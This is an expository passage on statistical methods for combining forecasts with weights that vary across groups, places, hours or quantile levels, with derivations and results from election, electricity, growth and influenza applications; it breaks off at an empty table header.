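Stacking chooses the weights of a linear pool of statistical models by how well the models predict data they have not seen. The weights maximise $\sum_n\log\sum_j w_jp_{jn}$, where $p_{jn}$ is the density that model $j$ gives to outcome $n$ after fitting all the other outcomes. These weights are the same for every outcome. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets them differ between groups of outcomes. Each group can be one series, such as the polls in one US state.

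Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight on forecaster $j$ in group $i$. The model is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{J}e^{a_{im}}},\qquad a_{iJ}=0,\qquad a_{ij}\sim N(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

The first equation is the softmax form that Matano and Irie also use. The score $a_{ij}$ is the log odds of forecaster $j$ against the last forecaster, so a score of zero gives the two equal weights. The mean $\mu_j$ is forecaster $j$'s typical score across groups, and the spread $\sigma_j$ measures how much the score varies between groups. The mean has a normal prior and the spread has a half-normal prior (a normal distribution cut off below zero), so the data determine how strongly the groups share their weights.

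If every spread is zero, all groups have the same scores, which gives shared weights. If every spread is infinite, the prior exerts no pull, and each group's weights depend only on its own record, which gives separate weights. Between these extremes, the estimate is approximately

$$a_{ij}\approx\frac{\hat a_{ij}/\lambda_{ij}^2+\mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{1/\lambda_{ij}^2+1/\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat a_{ij}$ is the estimate from the group's own record and $\lambda_{ij}$ is its standard error. Suppose there are two forecasters, the common mean is 0 (a weight of 0.50), and one group's own record gives a score of 2 (a weight of 0.88). The table shows the weight for a short record, with a standard error of 1, and for a record sixteen times as long.

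| Spread $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short record | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Long record | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Analysts often summarise a posterior by its highest point, the mode, because an optimiser finds it quickly. Here the mode is useless because it is always at complete sharing, whatever the data. When all the scores in a group of fifty states equal their mean, halving the spread doubles the prior density of each score and so multiplies their joint density by $2^{50}$. The likelihood stays finite, so the posterior density grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. But the region around that peak shrinks as fast as the density rises, so it holds little probability. Yao and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior, which fall in each region in proportion to its probability, and average the weights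 over the draws.

A surprise in one group affects the others only through the common mean and spread. For example, with eighteen countries, equally long records, a standard error of 1 and a known spread of 0.5, a rise of 1 in one country's own estimate raises its pooled estimate by 0.24 and every other country's by 0.04. The other countries' pooled estimates always move in the same direction as the first country's, and its neighbours' move no more than the rest.

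Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on polls for the 2016 US presidential election. They combined eight models, most of them variants of one polling model, and predicted each state's polls a week ahead. Because the models' relative quality changed during the campaign, they estimated the weights from the previous four weeks only. Over the whole campaign, hierarchical stacking had the best log score, followed by shared weights, separate weights and the single best model. Its lead was largest early in the year, when there were few polls, and shrank as the models' forecasts became more alike. It did better than shared weights except in states with few polls, where the two did about equally well. Separate weights ranked third overall but worked well in heavily polled states such as Florida close to election day.

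In a second test, five regression models predicted whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh, some with arsenic in their wells, would switch to a neighbour's well. The models' weights depended on household characteristics, including education. Only 7% of respondents had finished high school, and without pooling, chance results in this small group pushed the weights nearly to zero or one. With pooling, the weights hardly depended on education. Hierarchical stacking again had the best log score, and its predicted probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies.

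Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain from varying the weights with perfect knowledge of where each model is best. When the models' log scores differ clearly from case to case, an analyst with this knowledge would beat shared stacking weights by at least $-\log\rho$ per outcome, where $\rho$ is the largest share of cases in which any one model is best. If no model is best in more than half the cases, the gain is at least 0.69, equivalent to doubling the density on the actual outcome. In practice the gain is smaller, because the analyst has to learn from limited data where each model is best.

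Like any linear pool, hierarchical stacking cannot correct a bias that all the forecasters share. It is easy to use, though, because the Python package described in *BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) estimates the weights. One of the package's example models pulls a coefficient towards a common value across forecasters instead of across groups, so users should check which of the two their model does. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method in astronomy, with weights that vary with each star's measured properties.

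The basic prior treats all groups as equally similar. For the election, Yao and colleagues also tried a version that correlates the scores between states, $(a_{1j},\dots,a_{Nj})\sim N(\mu_j\mathbf 1,\,\sigma_j^2\Omega)$. They computed the correlation matrix $\Omega$ beforehand from past election results, racial makeup, education and other state data. The correlations helped a little, mainly in states with few polls and early in the year.

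### Distance

When the series have positions on a map, their distances can supply the correlations. Cabel, Sugasawa and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Spatial Predictive Synthesis*, let every coefficient of the synthesis regression depend on the location $s$:

$$y(s)=\theta_0(s)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_j(s)\,x_j(s)+e(s).$$

Each weight $\theta_j(s)$ follows a Gaussian process, a random surface whose heights at any set of places have a joint normal distribution. Its mean is $1/J$ everywhere, so the default is a simple average. With the exponential form that Cabel and colleagues use in their applications, the covariance between two places is

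$$\operatorname{cov}\{\theta_j(s),\theta_j(s')\}=\tau_j\,e^{-|s-s'|/g_j}.$$

The variance $\tau_j$ controls how far the weight strays from $1/J$, and the range $g_j$ controls how quickly the link between the weights at two places fades with distance. Suppose there are four forecasters, the range is 5 km, and one forecaster's weight is estimated from the data as 0.45 in one place. That forecaster's expected weight is then 0.41 at a distance of 1 km, 0.32 at 5 km and 0.25, an equal share, at 20 km.

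Cabel and colleagues justify the regression with two theorems. The first assumes that the outcome and the forecasts are all Gaussian processes, and that the forecasts are available at a finite number of places. The best approximation of the outcome is then a regression on the forecasts with coefficients that depend on location, and its error is uncorrelated with the forecasts. This approximation is best only in a limited sense, because an ideal rule would use each forecaster's whole surface to predict one place. Cabel and colleagues set that rule aside because it is hard to estimate.

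The theorem also gives little reason to expect the weights to vary much. With normal distributions, the best weights depend on the forecasts' covariances with each other and with the outcome. If those covariances are the same everywhere, so are the weights, and only the intercept can vary. The expression for the weight at the end of the proof is identical for every forecaster. The theorem supports a linear form, but whether different places need different weights has to be determined from the data.

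The second theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler risk, the average amount by which a forecast's log score falls short of the true density's. Cabel and colleagues prove that, for any sample size, the synthesis forecast is minimax, meaning that no other forecast has a lower risk in the worst case. They assume that the outcome's mean lies in a bounded range that includes zero, that the intercept has a flat prior on a bounded range, and that the priors are proportional to $1/\sigma$ for the noise and $1/\tau_j$ for the variance of each set of weights.

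The prior on $\tau_j$ makes the posterior improper. The likelihood stays positive when a forecaster's weights do not vary, so the posterior behaves like $1/\tau_j$ near zero and its integral is infinite. In the applications, Cabel and colleagues use inverse gamma priors, which avoid the problem, but the theorem does not cover them. A minimax result also concerns only the worst case, so it does not imply that the method beats equal weights on ordinary data.

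In one simulation, the outcome followed a different formula in each half of a square, and each of two forecasters had learned only one half. The mean squared error at new places was 1.33 for spatial synthesis, 2.61 for Bayesian model averaging and 4.19 for equal weights. Model averaging put nearly all its weight on one forecaster, so it did no better than that forecaster alone. This example is as favourable as possible to weights that vary by location. In a second set of simulations, with three general-purpose models and no such division, spatial synthesis still had lower errors than equal weights and model averaging in all four settings.

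Cabel and colleagues also used three models to predict whether hemlock trees grow in 17,743 forest stands in Michigan. Over 20 random splits of the data, spatial synthesis was better than equal weights at ranking stands with hemlock above those without. Equal weights and model averaging did no better than the best single model.

The largest application uses 22,817 Tokyo apartments from 2017, with 2,000 held back for testing. The first of its three forecasters fits a small regression around each of 438 train stations, the second fits a richer model in each of the city's 23 wards, and the third fits one model to the whole city. Synthesizing the three forecasts gave a mean squared error of 0.240 for the logarithm of the price, compared with 0.257 for boosted regression trees, 0.268 for a spatial regression and 0.579 for a spatial random forest. The comparison includes only these single models,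 not equal weights or the three forecasters on their own, so it is unclear how much of the 7% reduction in error relative to boosted trees came from letting the weights vary over the map.

The 95% intervals contained 89.9% of the 2,000 test prices, a shortfall of about ten standard errors, although Cabel and colleagues call this well calibrated. A likely cause is that the forecasters seem to have predicted the same apartments they were fitted to, and the synthesis weights came from those predictions. A model fitted to some fifty apartments around one station looks more accurate on those apartments than it will on new ones. Stacking avoids this by using leave-one-out densities, and McAlinn and colleagues avoided it by using genuine past forecasts.

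Forecasts for spatial data can be combined without linking the weights across locations. Presicce and Banerjee (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, combine many versions of one spatial model for satellite data. They choose stacking weights separately at each location to maximise the log score of past one-step forecasts, then average them into a single set. They prioritise speed on very large data sets. Linking the weights exactly with a Gaussian process is slow, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of locations. For Tokyo, Cabel and colleagues linked each apartment's weights directly to only five near neighbours, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of apartments.

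### Order

Hours of the day have an order, and so do quantile levels. Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, use both orders at once. For hour $h$ of day $t$ and quantile level $p$, the combined quantile is

$$Q_t(h,p)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_{jt}(h,p)\,Q_{jt}(h,p).$$

One study combined eight neural networks' forecasts of German electricity prices at each of 24 hours and 99 quantile levels. This takes 19,008 weights each day, while the 736 days of data contain only 17,664 prices.

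The weights start out equal. After each day's prices are published, the algorithm compares every forecaster with the combination, separately for each hour and level. If the price was above the combined quantile, a forecaster with a higher quantile gains credit in proportion to the gap, and one with a lower quantile loses credit. If the price was below, the gains and losses are reversed. Each euro of gap has the same weight as in the quantile loss. The running total is the forecaster's regret, which measures how much the combination would have gained by giving that forecaster more weight. The algorithm multiplies the regret by a learning rate and sets the new weight proportional to the exponential of the product. For example, with two forecasters, a learning rate of 2 and regrets that differ by 0.5, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

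The learning rate falls for a forecaster whose credits have been large or erratic, so one extreme day changes the weights less. A forgetting rate removes a small share of the old total each day. The algorithm needs only the running totals, not the earlier data. Under fairly general conditions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weighted average as the record grows.

Run separately for each hour and level, this gives what Berrisch and Ziel call pointwise weights. To link them, they express the weights through splines, which are smooth curves made of overlapping bumps:

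$$w_{jt}(h,p)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\varphi_a(h)\,\psi_b(p)\,\beta_{jabt}.$$

The functions $\varphi_a$ are bumps along the day, $\psi_b$ are bumps along the quantile levels, and the coefficients $\beta_{jabt}$ change every day. With few bumps, the algorithm has few coefficients to update. Alternatively, the algorithm can update every weight separately and then smooth the weights by penalising differences between neighbours. A heavy enough penalty makes the weights the same for all hours and levels. In the electricity test, Berrisch and Ziel used only this smoothing method because it had done better in their earlier simulations.

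They scored the forecasts on the last 554 days, up to the end of 2020. The table gives the CRPS without the usual factor of 2. Where it gives a range, the range covers three ways of tuning the settings. One fixed the settings after an initial period, and the other two kept revising them.

| | CRPS | Compared with the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.374 | +6.1% |
| Plain average | 1.295 | – |
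| Pointwise: separate weights | 1.2936 | −0.1% |
| Constant: shared weights | 1.2933 | −0.1% |
| Smoothing only | 1.2918 | −0.2% |
| Full: 15 tuned settings | 1.2886 to 1.2919 | −0.5% to −0.2% |
| Forgetting only | 1.2855 to 1.2930 | −0.7% to −0.2% |
| Smoothing and forgetting | 1.2845 to 1.2911 | −0.8% to −0.3% |

The plain average captures most of the gain from combining, and no version improves on it by as much as 1%. The best version's lead over the plain average is statistically significant, but the leads of the constant, pointwise and full versions are not. The full version does worse than the version with only smoothing and forgetting, probably because the record is too short to tune its fifteen settings well.

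Linking the weights contributed little. Adding smoothing to the best forgetting version lowered the CRPS from 1.2855 to 1.2845, about a tenth of the total gain. Berrisch and Ziel attribute most of the improvement to forgetting, which suggests that the forecasters' relative quality changed over time. One network had a large weight in the afternoon and evening until the spring of 2020, when Germany's first pandemic restrictions changed the demand for electricity.

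In the growth test, by contrast, linking cut the CRPS by 10% one quarter ahead. It helped more there because the separate weights were much noisier than in the electricity data. Each country's separate weights came from about seven quarters of data and could take any value. In the electricity data, the separate weights started equal, the algorithm moved them cautiously, and every hour had two years of daily outcomes.

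Smoothing did nearly eliminate quantile crossing. Quantiles crossed in at least one hour on all 554 days with pointwise weights, but on only five or six days with smoothing alone. Linking quantile levels in a similar way might help the model of Kobayashi and colleagues, whose nineteen levels are unconnected.

### Known and estimated loadings

Spline weights have the same algebraic form as factor weights. At a fixed quantile level, let the hours be the series $i$, and write $\lambda_{i\ell}=\varphi_\ell(i)$ for the height of bump $\ell$ at hour $i$ and $u_{j\ell t}$ for the coefficients. Then

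$$\theta_{ijt}=\sum_{\ell}\lambda_{i\ell}\,u_{j\ell t},$$

which is the factor equation of Kobayashi and colleagues, except that the loadings are known before any data arrive and are the same for every forecaster. The simplest splines show how this works. Place four triangular bumps at hours 1, 9, 17 and 25, each falling to zero at the next bump's centre. The loadings are then as follows.

| | Bump at 1 | Bump at 9 | Bump at 17 | Bump at 25 |
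|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 10 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Hour 11 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hour 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If the four coefficients are independent and equally uncertain, the weight for hour 11 has a correlation of 0.98 with the weight for hour 10, 0.31 with hour 18 and 0.30 with hour 3. No bump covers both hour 3 and hour 18, so their weights are uncorrelated. A factor model would have to estimate all these relationships from the forecasters' errors.

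The smoothing option that Berrisch and Ziel tested also fits this form, with one factor for every hour. Each smoothed weight is a weighted average of the unsmoothed weights, and the penalty determines the averaging coefficients, which act as loadings.

The other two methods also fit the pattern. In hierarchical stacking, the score is $a_{ij}=\mu_j+\sigma_jz_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is a standard normal draw. The common mean is a factor on which every group has a loading of 1, and each group also has its own factor with loading $\sigma_j$. In spatial synthesis, the range determines the correlation matrix of a forecaster's weights, and any matrix $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda\Lambda'$ equal to that correlation matrix can serve as the loadings. The methods therefore differ mainly in where the loadings come from.

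| | Hierarchical stacking | Spatial synthesis | Smoothed CRPS learning | Factor weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst must know | The groups | Distances | An order | Nothing about the series |
| Unknowns that set the links, for 18 countries and 4 forecasters | 6 | 10 | 1 | 450 |
| Effect of a surprise on other series | The same for all | Strongest nearby | Strongest for neighbours | Any size, either sign |
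| Default weights | A common value, learned | Equal | Equal | Zero |
| Change over time | Moving window of data | None | Daily | Quarterly |

The second row counts a mean and a spread for three forecasters (the fourth is the reference), a variance and a range for the intercept and four weights, one smoothing penalty, and the loadings in the growth application. The reduction is large, but it relies on the analyst being right about how the series are related. Eighteen countries have no natural order, so ordering them alphabetically would link weights for no reason. Geographic distance could also mislead, because Australia and Canada are far apart but both export raw materials. An analyst could instead measure distance by trade or by the similarity of past growth, much as Yao and colleagues built correlations between states from demographic data. Berrisch and Ziel suggest replacing the order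 in their penalty with a network of neighbouring series, which would suit places around the equator, where the first and last are adjacent.

Using a known structure can also rule out useful patterns. An exponential correlation is never negative, so the prior in spatial synthesis cannot include a tendency for a forecaster who gets better in oil-exporting countries to get worse in oil-importing ones. Factor weights can learn this pattern if it appears often enough in the data, but that condition is hard to meet with so few growth rates per loading.

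The two approaches could be combined by giving the loadings of similar countries a positive correlation in the prior of Kobayashi and colleagues, using a matrix such as $\Omega$ from the election model. Countries would then start with linked weights, but the data could still weaken or reverse the links. The drawback is that all the countries' loadings would have to be updated together instead of one country at a time.

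Knowing how the series are grouped, spaced or ordered matters most when a new one joins the set. If a nineteenth country has forecasts but no past outcomes, hierarchical stacking gives it weights close to the common mean, spatial synthesis bases its weights on those of nearby countries, and a spline interpolates them between its neighbours in the ordering. The factor model has no loadings for the new country, so the country's expected weights are zero until its own outcomes accumulate.

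## When shared weights beat separate weights

Whether several series should share weights depends on how much the right weights differ between series and how precisely they can be estimated from each series' own record. A short derivation gives an exact condition for the case of one forecaster whose right weight varies between series but stays constant over time.

### The break-even point

Let the right weight for series $i$ be $\theta_i=\mu+\eta_i$, where $\mu$ is the average weight and the departures $\eta_i$ are independent with variance $s^2$. The separate estimate uses only the record of series $i$ and equals $\hat\theta_i=\theta_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $v=c/T$ after $T$ periods. In a regression with one forecaster, $c$ is the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the forecasts, so weights are hard to estimate when outcomes are noisy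 or forecasts vary little. Adding a similar forecaster makes them even harder to estimate. If the second forecaster's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, $c$ is about five times as large for the same residual variance.

The simplest shared weight is the average of the $N$ separate estimates. For series $i$ it misses the right weight by $(\bar\eta-\eta_i)+\bar\varepsilon$, where the bars denote averages over the series. The bracket is the cost of treating the series as alike, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the estimation error that averaging fails to remove. If the estimation errors of any two series have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of the shared weight is

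$$\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)s^2+\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}\,v .$$

The shared weight wins when this is below $v$. Moving the terms in $v$ to one side and cancelling the factor $(N-1)/N$ leaves

$$s^2<v\,(1-\rho).$$

The number of series has dropped out. It affects the size of the gain or loss from sharing, but not which method is better.

The correlation matters because averaging can only remove errors that differ between series. If a shock pushes every country's estimate up by 0.1, their average is also 0.1 too high. In the regression with one forecaster, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two series' residuals multiplied by the correlation between their forecasts. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, as they might be for Norway and Sweden, $\rho$ is 0.72 and sharing can remove only 28% of the error variance. Sharing therefore helps less when series are exposed to the same shocks, even though an analyst would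 most naturally group them together.

Suppose that $c=1$ and $s=0.15$. If the average weight is 0.25, roughly two thirds of the right weights then lie between 0.10 and 0.40. When errors are uncorrelated, shared weights beat separate weights on records of up to 44 periods. The limit falls to 22 periods when $\rho=0.5$ and to 12 when $\rho=0.72$.

When a model discounts the past, the amount of data it effectively uses stops growing as the record lengthens. With a discount factor of 0.85 it levels off at about 6.7 periods, so $v$ stays near 0.15 when $c=1$. Shared weights would then beat separate weights for any $s$ below 0.39 if errors are uncorrelated, or below 0.27 if $\rho=0.5$. This may explain why linking the weights helped so much in the growth test.

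Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, prove a more general version for regressions with several predictors and many series. Separate regressions add $h/T$ to the unavoidable forecast error, where $h$ measures estimation noise and $T$ is the length of the record. A single pooled regression adds $\Delta$, which measures how much the coefficients differ and does not shrink as $T$ grows. Pooling is more accurate when $\Delta<h/T$.

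The noise term depends on the quarter being forecast. With one predictor, $h$ is smallest when the predictor is at its historical average and grows with the square of the distance from it. In an application to house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, pooling cut the average squared error by 8%, but separate regressions did better when the predictors were close to their averages. Forecasts of growth are far from their averages in a crisis, so sharing weights may help most then. But Pesaran and colleagues assume at most weak dependence between the series and leave strong common shocks to other work, so their condition has no counterpart to the factor $1-\rho$.

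### Partial pooling

An analyst who knows the average weight $\mu$ can do better than either extreme by moving each separate estimate part of the way towards it:

$$\tilde\theta_i=B\,\hat\theta_i+(1-B)\,\mu,\qquad B=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}.$$

The expected squared error is $s^2v/(s^2+v)$, which is smaller than both $s^2$ and $v$. In the example, $B$ is 0.36 after 25 periods and 0.69 after 100, so the series' weights differ more as evidence accumulates. Hierarchical stacking pools weights in much the same way, on the log-odds scale.

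The average usually has to be estimated from the data too. The table gives the expected squared error of a weight for eighteen series, still with $c=1$ and $s=0.15$.

| | Separate | Shared | Partial pooling, average known | Partial pooling, average estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 periods, $\rho=0$ | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 100 periods, $\rho=0$ | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 25 periods, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
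| 100 periods, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

With uncorrelated errors, estimating the average adds almost no error, because eighteen independent records determine it well. With $\rho=0.5$ and 25 periods, the error more than doubles, from 0.014 to 0.031, because the eighteen estimates share much of their error and averaging does not remove the shared part. A fixed target chosen in advance avoids this problem, even if it is somewhat wrong. Pooling towards 0.25 when the true average is 0.35 would raise the error only from 0.014 to 0.018.

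The analyst also has to estimate $s^2$, and common shocks can distort this estimate badly. The variance of the separate estimates across series is about $s^2+v(1-\rho)$, which is 0.0425 in the third row of the table. Someone who assumes independent errors would subtract the full $v=0.04$ and conclude that $s^2$ is 0.0025, when it is 0.0225. They would then pool the weights too strongly, and the expected error would be 0.040, which removes the whole gain over separate weights.

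Pesaran and colleagues found that intermediate methods were dependable in practice. One averages the separate and pooled forecasts, and another, empirical Bayes, pools each series' coefficients by an amount estimated from the data. For house prices, both beat separate regressions in more than 90% of the metropolitan areas. For 187 categories of US consumer prices, separate regressions gave the worst forecasts for 44% of the categories and full pooling for 40%. Empirical Bayes beat separate regressions for 98% and was never the worst. These regressions use economic predictors rather than other people's forecasts, but the estimation problem is the same.

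### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights are shared weights that need no estimation. In 2004, Stock and Watson used the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages beat more sophisticated combinations. This is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the available choices, so the best weights can never do worse.

Most explanations start from estimation error. Each coefficient estimated by regression on $T$ past periods adds roughly $1/T$ of the residual variance to the expected squared error of the next forecast. With $J$ forecasters and weights that sum to one, the total is about $(J-1)/T$ of that variance. Suppose two forecasters have errors with variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are 0.70 and 0.30, and equal weights give an error variance 5.6% higher. Estimated weights therefore need about 18 past periods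 to match equal weights. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, equal weights are only 1.1% worse, and estimated weights need about 90 periods, or more than 22 years of quarterly data.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with showing in 2009 that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues add a 2011 result by Elliott that bounds the possible gain from the best weights. This gain is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them.

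Besides estimation noise, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points to structural breaks as a cause. These are lasting changes in how the economy works, so the weights that were best before a break may be poor after it. Forecasts may also contain so little information about the outcome that the best weights are close to equal.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are optimal for combining whole distributions, using a family of scores that includes the CRPS. If all the forecasters have the same expected score, the best constant weights in a linear pool maximize the forecasters' average disagreement. Equal weights do this under a further symmetry condition, similar to the requirement for point forecasts that all error variances be equal and all covariances be equal. Few groups of forecasters meet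 these conditions exactly, but many come close.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy have trouble distinguishing estimated weights from equal ones, which weakens the evidence for the puzzle. Both combinations use the same forecasting models, and the noise in those models can easily hide even large differences caused by the weights. A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the weights do not matter. Comparisons of shared and separate weights probably have the same problem.

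### Shrinking towards equal weights and towards zero

A penalty that makes weights less erratic has to pull them towards something, and the choice affects the forecasts. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, write the error of a combined forecast without an intercept as

$$\hat y_t-y_t=y_t\Bigl(\sum_jw_j-1\Bigr)+\sum_jw_j\,(f_{jt}-y_t).$$

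The last term contains the forecasters' own errors. The first term is an extra error that is zero only if the weights sum to one. If four forecasters all correctly predict growth of 3% and their weights sum to 0.6, the combined forecast is 1.8%.

An intercept corrects this only on average. If growth averages 2.5%, an intercept of 1.0 makes up for the missing 0.4 of weight, and the forecast rises to 2.8%. But if all four forecasters correctly predict a slump of −5%, the combination predicts −2%. Shrinking the weights towards zero pulls every forecast towards the series' average, including correct warnings of a crisis. This can help if forecasters exaggerate swings. The prior in Kobayashi and colleagues' factor model pulls the weights towards zero, so a user should check whether the forecasters do exaggerate.

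Shrinking towards equal weights leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged. The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights pulls them towards equal values if they must sum to one, because the sum of squares is then smallest when they are equal. Without that constraint, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, note that the penalty has the same effect as adding a constant $\lambda$ to every forecaster's error variance. With uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 4, the better forecaster's weight is 0.80. Adding 3 to both variances lowers it to 0.64, and it approaches 0.50 as $\lambda$ grows.

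Thompson and colleagues use this penalty together with partial pooling across series. They choose all the series' weights $w^{(k)}$ at once to minimise

$$\sum_k\Bigl(w^{(k)\prime}\Sigma^{(k)}w^{(k)}+\lambda\lVert w^{(k)}\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert\bar w-w^{(k)}\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

where $\Sigma^{(k)}$ is the covariance matrix of the forecasters' errors for series $k$ and $\bar w$ is the average of the series' weights. With $\gamma=0$ the weights are separate, and as $\gamma$ grows they become fully shared.

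The first test of the method used artificial data with 50 forecasters and 50 periods. Fully shared weights did much better than separate weights when the same forecasters were good at every series, and worse when skill in one series was unrelated to skill in another. Adding unrelated series made fully shared weights perform worse still. Partly shared weights came close to the better of the two in both cases, and beat both when skill was partly related across series.

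For real data, Thompson and colleagues used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They combined 34 forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment, one and two years ahead, which makes six series. With at most 90 quarters of data and 33 free weights per series, the rule of thumb above implies that estimating separate weights adds more than a third to the error variance. The table gives the squared error relative to equal weights, averaged over the six series, for weights that sum to one but may be negative. The amount of sharing, $\gamma$, was always chosen by cross-validation, which tests each value on observations left out of the estimation.

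| Squared error relative to equal weights | Separate | Fully shared | Partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, $\lambda$ fixed | 1.059 | 0.894 | 0.856 |
| 2017–2019, $\lambda$ also tuned | 0.843 | 0.877 | 0.800 |
| 2020–2021, $\lambda$ fixed | 1.046 | 1.007 | 0.995 |
| 2020–2021, $\lambda$ also tuned | 0.968 | 0.997 | 0.973 |

With a fixed penalty, separate weights did worse than equal weights, while shared weights did 14% better. Once cross-validation also chose the pull towards equal weights, separate weights did nearly as well and beat fully shared ones. Much of the benefit of sharing was therefore stability, which a better choice of $\lambda$ could also provide. The sample is small, with twelve quarters in the first period and eight in the second. The overall ratio is 0.800, but the ratios for individual series range from 0.418 to 1.562.

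In a separate test on 2015 to 2019, full sharing, which gave growth, inflation and unemployment the same weights, made two-year-ahead forecasts of growth and inflation about 15% better but those of unemployment about 40% worse. The $s^2$ in the derivation was probably large for unemployment, and a single weight could not allow for that.

### Influenza ensembles

Forecasters of influenza in the United States have tested the trade-off more directly, because the same models predict the epidemic in many places at once. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes eleven weekly series on the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, one for the whole country and one for each of ten regions.

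Ray and Reich (2018), in *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, combined three models' forecasts of the week in which the season starts, the week of its peak and the height of the peak. One model simply used the distribution of past seasons, and the other two also used recent data. Ray and Reich compared six ensembles, trained on fourteen seasons and tested on the next five:

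| Scheme | Estimated weights |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | None |
| Constant weights, separate for each region and target | 99, of which 66 are free |
| Four schemes with weights that vary during the season, separate for each region and target | Sums of regression trees, with no fixed number of weights |

Constant weights had the best average log score. They were narrowly better than equal weights, but not significantly different from the two better individual models or the version whose weights changed only with the week of the season. That version was the most consistent across regions and seasons. Letting the weights also depend on the models' uncertainty or on current illness levels made the scores worse, and the version without a complexity penalty did much worse than the best ones. Ray and Reich plot the scores but don't tabulate them.

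Their results do not show whether regional weights improved the forecasts, because no scheme estimated a single set of weights for all regions. Estimating separate weights was feasible for the constant scheme because it had only two free weights for each region and target. The evidence that it beat equal weights is also weak, because there were only five test seasons and the regions were strongly correlated.

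Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) included shared weights in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. They combined 21 forecasting systems from four research teams to predict seven targets in the eleven regions. Four targets were illness levels over the coming weeks, and three described the whole season. They fixed five schemes in advance and scored them by leaving out one of seven seasons at a time. The score is the typical probability that the ensemble gave to values close to the outcome, so higher is better.

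| Weights vary by | Number of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 0 | Lower than the others |
| System | 21 | 0.400 |
| System and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 42 | 0.406 |
| System and target | 147 | 0.404 |
| System, target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

Region-specific weights were not worthwhile. They multiplied the number of weights by eleven and lowered the score from 0.404 to 0.400, which was no better than using 21 weights for everything. The derivation suggests that this is because each region has only one peak per season. In this test, a region's 20 free weights for the peak therefore had to be estimated from six past peaks. Sharing weights across regions increased this to 66 peaks, although these were correlated. The systems' relative quality probably differed little between regions, so there was little to gain from separate weights.

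Weekly and seasonal targets seemed to need different weights. One system received 42% of the weight for the weekly targets, while the largest weight for the seasonal targets was 26% and went to a different system. Using separate weights for each group gave the best score, but the lead was small, since 0.406 is 1.5% more probability than 0.400. The score differences are small partly because the weights in a linear pool must be positive and sum to one, which limits the harm from noisy estimates.

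Reich and colleagues chose the scheme with 42 weights before the 2017/18 season and submitted its forecasts during it. The scheme scored 0.337, compared with 0.321 for the CDC's unweighted average, and came second of 29 entries, behind an ensemble of human judgements. The season was unusually severe, which makes the result more impressive. But more than two thirds of the 28 models in the CDC's average were not among the 21 systems, so the 5% gain reflects different models as well as different weights.

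Performance weights have since been less reliable. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, studied forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions over three seasons from 2022 to 2025. They compared the CDC's current method, an unweighted median of the submitted forecasts, with six trained ensembles. Each trained ensemble used a weighted median or a weighted mean, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. Model $m$ received a weight proportional to $e^{-\theta r_m}$, where $r_m$ is its recent error relative to a simple baseline, and no weight could exceed 0.3.

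This scheme has one weight per model, so between 4 and 31 weights depending on the week and the level. But only one number, $\theta$, comes from optimising the ensemble's recent score, and $\theta=0$ gives equal weights. Frutos and colleagues estimated one set of weights for the national total and another for all states and territories together. The table gives the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS, relative to the unweighted median, so values below 1 are better.

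| | Median, 2 weeks | Median, 4 weeks | Median, 6 weeks | Mean, 2 weeks | Mean, 4 weeks | Mean, 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
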